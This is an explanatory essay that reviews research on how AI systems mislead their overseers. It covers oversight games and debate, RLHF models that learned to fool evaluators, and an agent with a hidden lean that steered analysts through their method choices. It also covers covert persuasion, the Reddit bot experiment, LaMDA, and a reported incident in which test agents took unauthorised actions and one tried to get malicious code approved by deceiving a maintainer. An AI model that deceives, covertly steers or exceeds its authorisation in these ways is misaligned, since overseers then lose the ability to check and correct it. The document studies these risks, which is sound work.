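The first test of this shape used a counting game that has nothing to do with deception. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can't lose, because the opponent can only get to somewhere between 17 and 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning positions, so the first player should say "1" and then stop at 6, 11 and 16. A first player who knows this strategy always wins, however intelligent the second player is. The models' ratings showed all three stages.

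Some kinds of oversight may work like this too. If deception skill can never be more than 200 points above a guard's detection skill, the guard wins 24% of the time even against the best possible deceiver. The guard still loses about three times out of four, so a ceiling on deception skill helps only if it is low.

Engels and colleagues then tried games that more closely resemble oversight. In Mafia, one of six players is secretly the Mafia and eliminates one of the five villagers each night. During the day, the players talk and vote on whom to remove, and the villagers try to identify the Mafia. Models with greater general ability played both roles better, but detection improved faster with ability than deception did.

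If detection has the steeper slope, a deceiver's lead in general ability helps it less as both sides improve. Suppose detection has a slope of 1, deception has a slope of 0.5, and the game is even when both players have a general rating of 1,000. A deceiver at 1,400 then has a 200-point advantage in the game over a guard at 1,000, and the guard wins 24% of the time. If both improve by 400 points, the guard gains 400 points in the game and the deceiver gains 200, which makes the game even. After another 400 points each, the guard wins 76% of the time, although the deceiver still leads by 400 points in general ability.

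This would be encouraging for AI systems that monitor other AI systems, but less so for a human overseer, whose ability doesn't rise with each new model. If she stays at 1,000 while the deceiver goes from 1,400 to 1,800, her chances fall from 24% to 9%, even with the favourable slopes. Her chances depend on how much the deceiver gains from ability, and in Mafia it did gain. All five villagers were also the same model, so a better model improved all five at once.

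Engels and colleagues also tested debate, over three rounds and with a third model as the judge. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, more capable judges performed better, but debaters' performance barely changed with their capability. Two other question sets gave similar results, though one was noisier. On a fourth, capability made mostly little difference in either role. Each set contributed only 20 questions. Results were also mixed across the other two games, with greater capability favouring the deceiver in one and the guard in the other.

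The debate results stayed flat as the debaters became more capable, but a lone deceiver might still benefit from greater capability. In every debate, one side argues for the right answer, and a better model strengthens that side too. If the two sides' improvements cancel out, the results don't change.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of models could bridge a large gap, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose both slopes are 1, and a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game against a deceiver of equal general ability. The guard then has a 50% chance against a deceiver 400 points more able. If one trusted model is placed halfway between them, the guard in each of the two contests has a 76% chance of winning, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. But if a guard and deceiver of equal general ability are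 evenly matched in the game, direct oversight across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step version 6%.

Intermediaries therefore help only when the game already favours the guard. In the researchers' numerical examples, oversight's chance of success stayed below 52% for a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, their online summary of the work, adds that this chance quickly falls to nearly zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points.

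The slopes are rough estimates. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer. They point out that some models may score well because people like their answers, not because the models are more intelligent. This matters in a study of deception because being good at pleasing people could directly help a model deceive them. The strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models in the 2026 persuasion experiments.

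### Single advisers and debates

In consultancy experiments, researchers give a judge a single adviser to see what a more capable deceiver gains when nobody opposes it. The adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge, who knows less than the adviser, decides whether to accept that answer. Unlike in the political studies, the questions have known correct answers, so researchers can tell when a judge has been misled rather than just persuaded.

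*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with one such adviser than with two advisers who debated. In the 2023 experiment, by Michael and colleagues, many of the human judges' errors arose from the information gap, because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

One of the 2024 experiments varied the adviser's strength. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. This is about the most direct evidence that a bigger capability gap makes a judge easier to mislead.

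Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, she decides correctly 70% of the time. A stronger adviser might persuade her to accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and her accuracy would fall to 65%. But if 90% of the adviser's answers were right, the same change would raise her accuracy from 78% to 85%. She would then be right to trust it more, even though she would accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

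*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) raises another objection to consultancy. A model may argue poorly for an answer it wouldn't have given itself, which would make the single adviser look worse than it is. But the cases that matter for detecting manipulation are those where the model is assigned a wrong answer. If it argues half-heartedly in those cases, the danger would look smaller than it is, so the objection doesn't reassure overseers.

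*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream scientific views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate between AIs, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from a single AI. Accuracy fell most when the AI adviser disagreed with their initial view, from 65.5% to 52.6% (guessing would give 50%), so the adviser must have talked many of them out of correct answers.

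*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that a single adviser made human judges more confident without making them more accurate. An overseer who relies on doubt to tell her when to investigate might therefore not feel any. Debate significantly improved human accuracy and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. Of the group methods, combining several judges' votes with more weight for the confident ones helped most.

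In these experiments, an opponent of similar strength gave human judges useful protection. The experimenters knew the answers to the questions, and a debater could usually find something wrong with a false claim. The results don't settle the harder case described earlier, in which neither side can find the flaw in a long argument. Also, most overseers get one report from one system, which is closer to consultancy than to debate.

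### AI models as stand-ins for overseers

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often use weaker AI models in their place. This also lets researchers control the overseer's ability, which they can't do with people. These experiments have produced an odd result about whether more capable overseers are harder to fool.

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, had models play sceptics with invented personal backgrounds while other models tried to convince them of propaganda-like statements. Among four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, the mid-sized ones were the easiest to persuade. Perhaps the smallest model couldn't follow an argument well enough to be much affected by it, while the largest had more knowledge to set against it. If so, an overseer who gets somewhat better at understanding arguments could at first become easier to mislead,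 and only later harder.

Roy's measure leaves this uncertain. The study used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare each sceptic's spread of answers before and after the conversation. This statistic is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets move apart, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A sceptic who goes from 50% belief to 80% gets the same score as one who goes from 50% to 20%. A model that changes its answers erratically could therefore look persuadable.

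*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found a similar irregularity in six models, five of them with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Resistance to persuasion didn't rise steadily with size, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, was among the most resistant. Neither study included the most capable models of its time, and four sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend. A model may also change its stated answer because it has been trained to agree with whoever it is talking to, in which case the change is little evidence of whether the argument would have convinced a person.

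Roy used models as sceptics for lack of time and resources, and reasoned that they should approximate human beliefs because they had learned from human writing. The 2026 debate experiment, which tested both human and AI judges, gives a reason to doubt this. Debate helped the people, but its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to decline. When several copies of one model judged together, they found wrong positions at least as persuasive as right ones. A researcher who tested only the AI judges could have concluded that debate does little to protect people.

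These tests leave out some parts of an overseer's situation. A model judging a transcript hasn't worked with the adviser for six months or got used to it being right. It isn't short of time before a meeting, and it has no colleague to ask who remembers last year's discount. It may also have been trained on much the same text as the adviser, so the two could share mistakes that a person with experience of the business would notice.

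Stand-ins are more useful for comparing set-ups, such as testing whether a second adviser helps or whether the deceiver's advantage is levelling off. Researchers can then check the most promising results with people. Stand-ins can't show how often an agent would mislead a particular overseer, which is the figure she would most like to have. The retail analyst has no Chatbot Arena rating and no measured skill at catching misleading reports, so nobody can apply the Elo formula to her.

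## Experiments that target the judgement of evaluators and experts

Some experiments ask people to check work or make a decision rather than give their opinion on a policy. An influential 2024 experiment used small language models that few people would call more capable than the evaluators who checked their answers.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Answers to both tasks could be checked, because careful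 readers with no time limit had already settled the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each that a correct program must pass.

The researchers paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned up to $9 per judgement.

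Rating every attempt a model makes in training would take too many people, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings of programs to train one for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

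| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved more of them. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the second row, the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

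The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the models' mistakes had become harder to spot. The reading model made up evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense, and an argument could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

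Training can produce this effect without the model planning to mislead anyone. Suppose a model can't improve at the task, and half of its wrong answers come with a muddled argument and half with a fluent one. Raters approve 30% of the muddled ones and 70% of the fluent ones. If training makes the model imitate its approved answers, 70% of its wrong answers will be fluent after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three. Over those three rounds, the share of its wrong answers that raters approve rises from 50% to 67%. The model doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, and nobody rewards it for fooling anyone.

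This is manipulation by the definition used here, because the training favoured these outputs for their ability to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports calling the original outputs manipulative, and suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

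The programming result is less surprising, since the researchers rewarded the model for passing the kind of tests they knew evaluators would write. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because developers widely use that kind of feedback.

Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, so the three-minute limit created an information gap even though the evaluators had the whole passage. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' time or ability, so their results don't show how much more of either would have helped. They point out that much real feedback comes from untrained, anonymous people who spend about a minute on each judgement.

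Both models had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. But the experiment shows that a model can get better at misleading its evaluators without getting better at anything else.

### A lean set by coin flip

Experts often have to choose between reasonable options, with no right answer to score their choices against. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

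The analysts had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend rolling it out or discontinuing it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Along the way they faced four choices of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
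- whether to compare the farms' levels of output, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

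On the four choices of method, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent then disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

In about three-quarters of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position of her own nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or proposal in a discussion to pull later ones towards it.

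When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. None of them suspected that the agent's position had been fixed in advance.

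The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may look, because someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about farms, not about who suggested the measure. Still, a manager who reads her answer can't tell how she arrived at that measure. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Self-reports can miss other influences too. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

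The agent's lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. It moved the analysts by 17 points, equivalent to following the lean about 58% of the time, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The lean also did not significantly increase how often analysts recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the earlier choices had already largely shaped the recommendations. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations knowing only which way the agent leaned on each of the four methods, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and with 50 people spread over 16 possible combinations of leans, some of that accuracy may be due to chance. Such an influence is plausible, though, because the methods determine the estimate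 and a sensible analyst bases her recommendation on the estimate.

An agent that wanted a particular recommendation could therefore try to influence the choices leading up to the final decision rather than the decision itself. If it needed all four choices to go its way, and analysts followed its lean on each one independently 86% of the time, it would succeed in about 55% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. Unlike the agent in the retail example, which had to conceal thirty-nine models, this one could succeed while discussing every choice openly with the analyst.

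The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result, and registering late weakens this protection. The late registration could matter for a borderline finding such as the 17 points, but it seems unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points from a coin flip.

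Training in causal inference didn't stop the analysts from following the agent. But nearly a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all of them were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had a firm view on whether a cooperative should care about yield per hectare or yield relative to costs. The trial included only practitioners, so it also can't show whether beginners would have followed the agent even more often.

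Nobody normally tells an agent which method to favour, but agents have preferences anyway. An agent that was not told which method to favour picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts in different offices use the same agent, their reports may well agree because they all took its advice, and a reader could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

### Whether the agent manipulated the analysts

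The agent arguably did manipulate the analysts. People can normally infer something about an adviser's assessment of the evidence from the recommendation, but not when a coin flip determined it. The analysts could check every argument, but they were wrong about why they were hearing those arguments and not the opposing ones. Many would probably object if they found out. The partisan investigators described earlier benefit from the same mistake.

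On the other hand, the agent said nothing false and withheld no data, and an analyst could have asked for the case against its proposal at any time. Both options were defensible, so following the agent didn't make anyone's analysis wrong. An analyst with a deadline and no strong view loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

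Two further versions of the trial could show how much the hidden coin flip contributed to the agent's influence, which the original trial can't. In one, the agent would disclose that a coin flip had chosen its side. If analysts then followed it much less often, much of its original influence came from their false belief about where the advice came from. In the other, the agent would name its preferred option without arguing for it. If analysts still followed it 86% of the time, the arguments were unnecessary and the analysts were mostly deferring to the agent.

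Until someone runs those versions, the trial is best read as a measure of how much deference an agent could exploit. It shows that a manipulative agent could gain a great deal from these analysts while keeping every sentence honest. It doesn't show whether they would accept a bad suggestion just as readily, or notice something odd and start asking questions.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful ways to handle an emotional problem were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

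Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser that tried to help. A second had an adviser with the hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. A third had an adviser with the same kind of aim and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
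|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Moved to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Called the adviser helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Two of these figures differ in the paper's abstract, which gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral adviser on money, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the adviser with a hidden aim. The effect is large with either pair.

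Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to sway about money, where they may trust an AI to be objective. Their numbers only weakly support this. Even with a neutral adviser, people moved towards harmful options more often in the money decisions. Relative to that baseline, the hidden aim added nearly the same amount for money (33 points) as for emotional problems (30 points). With the abstract's figures, the increase is smaller for money than for emotional problems.

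The psychological tactics didn't lead more people to choose harmful options. They had mixed effects on the ratings, with somewhat larger shifts for money and smaller ones for emotional problems. Perhaps a language model told to steer someone already uses most of these tactics. Even for the adviser with the full list, the most common tactic was to make people feel good, and it made up information in only about 4% of its replies about money.

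Tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the adviser had a hidden motive, but some brought it up in their feedback. In the money decisions, 13% did so when the adviser had only a hidden aim, 29% when it also had tactics, and none when it was neutral. If tactics arouse more suspicion without making a manipulator more successful, it is better off without them, and an overseer who watches for flattery and false urgency could miss the more dangerous adviser.

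Complaints were better evidence than silence. One person's silence is almost no evidence that an adviser is honest, since 87% of those with the plain manipulative adviser raised no concerns. But if 20 people each have an independent 13% chance of raising a concern, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will. An organisation that collects these concerns could notice a pattern that no individual user would. This would work less well for emotional advice, where 8% raised concerns about the plain manipulative adviser and 2.5% about the neutral one, a difference that chance could explain.

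The participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and it wasn't their job to catch a bad adviser. In the financial decisions, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. So were people who trusted AI more, though that association wasn't statistically significant. An overseer may be more sceptical because she has been asked to be, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

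### How expertise changes scrutiny

If experts check an AI's work more thoroughly, they should be harder to mislead, at least when there is a mistake to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Khape and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise use the same AI agent on the same task, a hiring assessment from a large American company. The participants said what they were thinking as they worked.

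Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less of the task. Nobody told the agent to mislead anyone, so the study is about errors and deference, not manipulation. Twenty participants are enough to reveal patterns but too few to measure them precisely, and having to explain their thoughts aloud may have made participants more careful.

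The experts in this study seem more careful than those in the Anthropic trial, but the two results are compatible. An invalid solution contains an error that an expert can find, such as a number that doesn't follow from the data. The options in the Anthropic trial were all defensible, so an analyst could have examined every line of code and found nothing wrong. To catch a one-sided choice between reasonable methods, she would have had to ask which other methods she could have used and whether they would have changed the answer.

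Expertise doesn't always help, even when there is a right answer. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Deferring to the tool may harm skilled readers' performance more because they would have caught more of the cancers it misses.

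The experts in the hiring task also finished less because they were more cautious. Unless somebody checked the results, an employer who counts completed work would rate them below colleagues who delegated more and produced invalid results. This puts pressure on overseers to be less cautious, regardless of how persuasive the AI is. For example, the retail analyst might miss the three o'clock meeting if she asked her agent for every model it fitted.

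### Ground truth, stakes and the people tested

The four experiments differ in ways that affect what an overseer can learn from them.

| Experiment | Was there a right answer? | What was at stake? | Who took part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, settled in advance | A few dollars per judgement | Paid evaluators checking AI answers |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | No, both options defensible | A recommendation to a fictional cooperative | Analysts working with an AI agent |
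| Sabour and colleagues | Yes, chosen by the researchers | Nothing outside the experiment | Members of the public seeking advice |
| Ma and colleagues | Solutions could be invalid | A real hiring test, taken for research | Professionals with varied expertise |

Wen and colleagues' evaluators come closest to one kind of real overseer, the rater whose judgements train a model. They knew their job was to catch wrong answers, and they earned more when they did. They also judged one answer at a time with no competing commitments, which may be better conditions than many reviewers have. They still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task. Given these conditions, that is strong evidence that a model can mislead raters who have three minutes to read.

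The analysts in the Anthropic trial look more like the retail analyst, but they worked with the agent. An overseer who first sees a finished report might be more independent, because she hasn't spent an hour with the agent's arguments. She also can't object at each step, however, and the other options may no longer be visible by the time she reads the report.

The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People may take more care with their own money or their employer's than with a fictional cooperative's, but study participants have agreed to spend the time, while overseers at work are often trying to save time. Ethics limits what researchers can do about this. Sabour and colleagues screened out people who might suffer distress, used imaginary decisions and told everyone the truth afterwards, which made the setting less realistic.

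None of the four tested experts in their own field against an agent that secretly favoured an option the researchers knew to be bad. An organisation could run something close to that test by applying the coin-flip check described earlier to old cases, with reviewers who haven't seen them. Bad choices would then harm nobody. The reviewers would need enough time to check, and some should work under their normal deadlines.

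## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose what people discuss with an AI and for how long. At home, people choose their own subjects, and few choose politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far a chatbot could change people's minds under those conditions.

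### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, to use it. After four weeks, when people were used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when it was relevant, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the assistant without the instruction. After eight weeks, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of UBI.

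The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments produced a change of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert effect was only just statistically significant overall, and on the $1,500 proposal alone it was too small to distinguish from zero.

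Velez and colleagues explain that persuasion requires people to receive a message and accept it, and that their chatbot struggled with both. It raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. The researchers had picked UBI because it relates to many everyday subjects, and halfway through they added an economics news story and topic suggestions to give the chatbot more chances to raise it.

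The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of getting at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who got an argument because of the instruction, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual subjects offered more openings got more than twice as many arguments as people with the fewest openings, but their views didn't change more.

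Some of the effect may have worn off before the survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those who got an argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The researchers warn that these people weren't a random sample, so this is only weak evidence.

They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which would be easier to notice and might drive users away. Even the restrained version made people rate the assistant as more biased and more inclined to persuade, and made them less willing to recommend it.

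The change in ratings was too small to help an individual user much. The covert group's score for "trying to persuade" was 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the covert group would be more suspicious than a random member of the control group only about 54% of the time. The researchers could detect the difference because about 2,000 people gave ratings. The covert group also trusted the assistant as much as the others and used it about as often.

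### Why an overseer is easier to reach

The retail analyst has to read her agent's report, so the agent can bring up discounts before she does. A user who finds a chatbot biased can switch to another one, but the analyst probably uses whatever her employer bought.

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test during the first four weeks that comes closer to her situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was secretly instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

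| What the chatbot did | Who chose the subject | Change in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about UBI for eight weeks | Participants | 0.034 |
| The same, for people who got an argument because of the instruction | Participants | 0.068 |
| Covertly favoured social media | Researchers | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about UBI once | Researchers | 0.36 |

The ratio between the covert effects is rough because the two subjects differ. But the social media test suggests that a hidden slant can work fairly well once people have a reason to discuss the subject. Suppose a reviewer's ratings follow a bell curve and half of the reports score above her threshold for approval. Raising every rating by 0.168 standard deviations would increase the approval rate to about 57%, or 67 extra approvals per thousand reports.

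Opinions about UBI are an imperfect guide to professional judgements in other ways. An overseer may be harder to sway because she reads to find faults and can check a claim against the data. But she may be easier to sway when she has no view yet on which branches to compare, since the agent has no existing opinion to overcome. The analysts in Anthropic's trial followed their agent's lean on 86% of such choices.

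Checking a model's output by questioning the model can also give it more opportunities to persuade. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG. When they tried to validate a language model's output, the model pushed its suggestions harder, even when the suggestions were wrong. An overseer may therefore do better to check a report against the data than to question the model that wrote it.

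### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to the Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

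The accounts posed as people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists invented identities including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Linch reports that the Reddit accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed people's minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the model's written arguments in the style of the same forum at about the 78th percentile. Linch thinks that being unethical made the Reddit test more realistic in one way, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would probably also lie to them.

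The researchers dropped the study after the backlash and never published the data, so outsiders can't check how they counted successes or which users they compared the accounts with. A percentile also only ranks an account against other users, so if most users hardly ever change anyone's mind, an account could reach the 98th percentile and still fail most of the time. The people the accounts argued with had come to the forum to hear the other side, which probably made them easier to persuade than most.

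Even a published success rate wouldn't show whether the arguments or the invented life stories persuaded people. That would require a comparison with accounts that made the same arguments without a false identity. Humans also reviewed the comments before posting them, so the accounts weren't running on their own, although the reviewers were checking for harmful content rather than weak arguments.

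The moderators learned of the test from the researchers, who contacted them as part of a planned disclosure, according to Ho (2025). The forum had extensive rules and active moderators, who evidently hadn't uncovered the operation themselves in four months. This doesn't depend on the missing data, and it is decent evidence that people can read and answer AI-written arguments without realising that someone is running a campaign.

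The main ethical objection was that nobody had agreed to take part. Some people discussing painful subjects were replying to an invented victim. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced legal demands against the researchers. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. Other researchers can't easily repeat the test in an acceptable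 form, because asking people for consent would put them on their guard.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

One of the best-known cases of an AI winning over its tester involved LaMDA, a Google conversational model far weaker than today's systems. Google had asked Blake Lemoine, an engineer, to check whether the model produced discriminatory or hateful language. After months of talking to it, he became convinced that it was sentient.

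Lemoine then acted on LaMDA's behalf. He took his case to Google executives, who rejected it. He invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA, and said it had asked him to find one. In June 2022 he went public and released an edited transcript of his conversations with it. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the following month.

By the definition used here, LaMDA probably didn't manipulate him. Google trained it partly on people's ratings of whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. A vivid answer to a question about its inner life could score well on all three, but nothing suggests the training favoured such answers because they misled people.

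Lemoine's own questions also contributed. Near the start of the published conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear. If so, it may also have told him what he wanted to hear.

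An overseer can therefore come to act on behalf of a system that has no plan to recruit her and no great ability. Lemoine was looking for offensive language but was influenced on a different question, whether LaMDA was sentient. He had no agreed answer to check against, and LaMDA could always give him another fluent reply.

Blake Lemoine's case can't show how often such cases occur, because it became famous for being unusual. Many other people at Google had used LaMDA without concluding that it was sentient. Lemoine's conviction also gave LaMDA little power, because he couldn't change the company's policy alone. The outcome might have been different if he had been able to.

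### An attempt on a software maintainer

In July 2026, a much more capable system tried to deceive someone who could approve or reject its work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

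AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused things that an earlier agent had left online.

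In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It tried to get the code approved by a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task. This makes it a much clearer attempt at manipulation than the Lemoine case.

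The maintainer wasn't persuaded and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm from the incident, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

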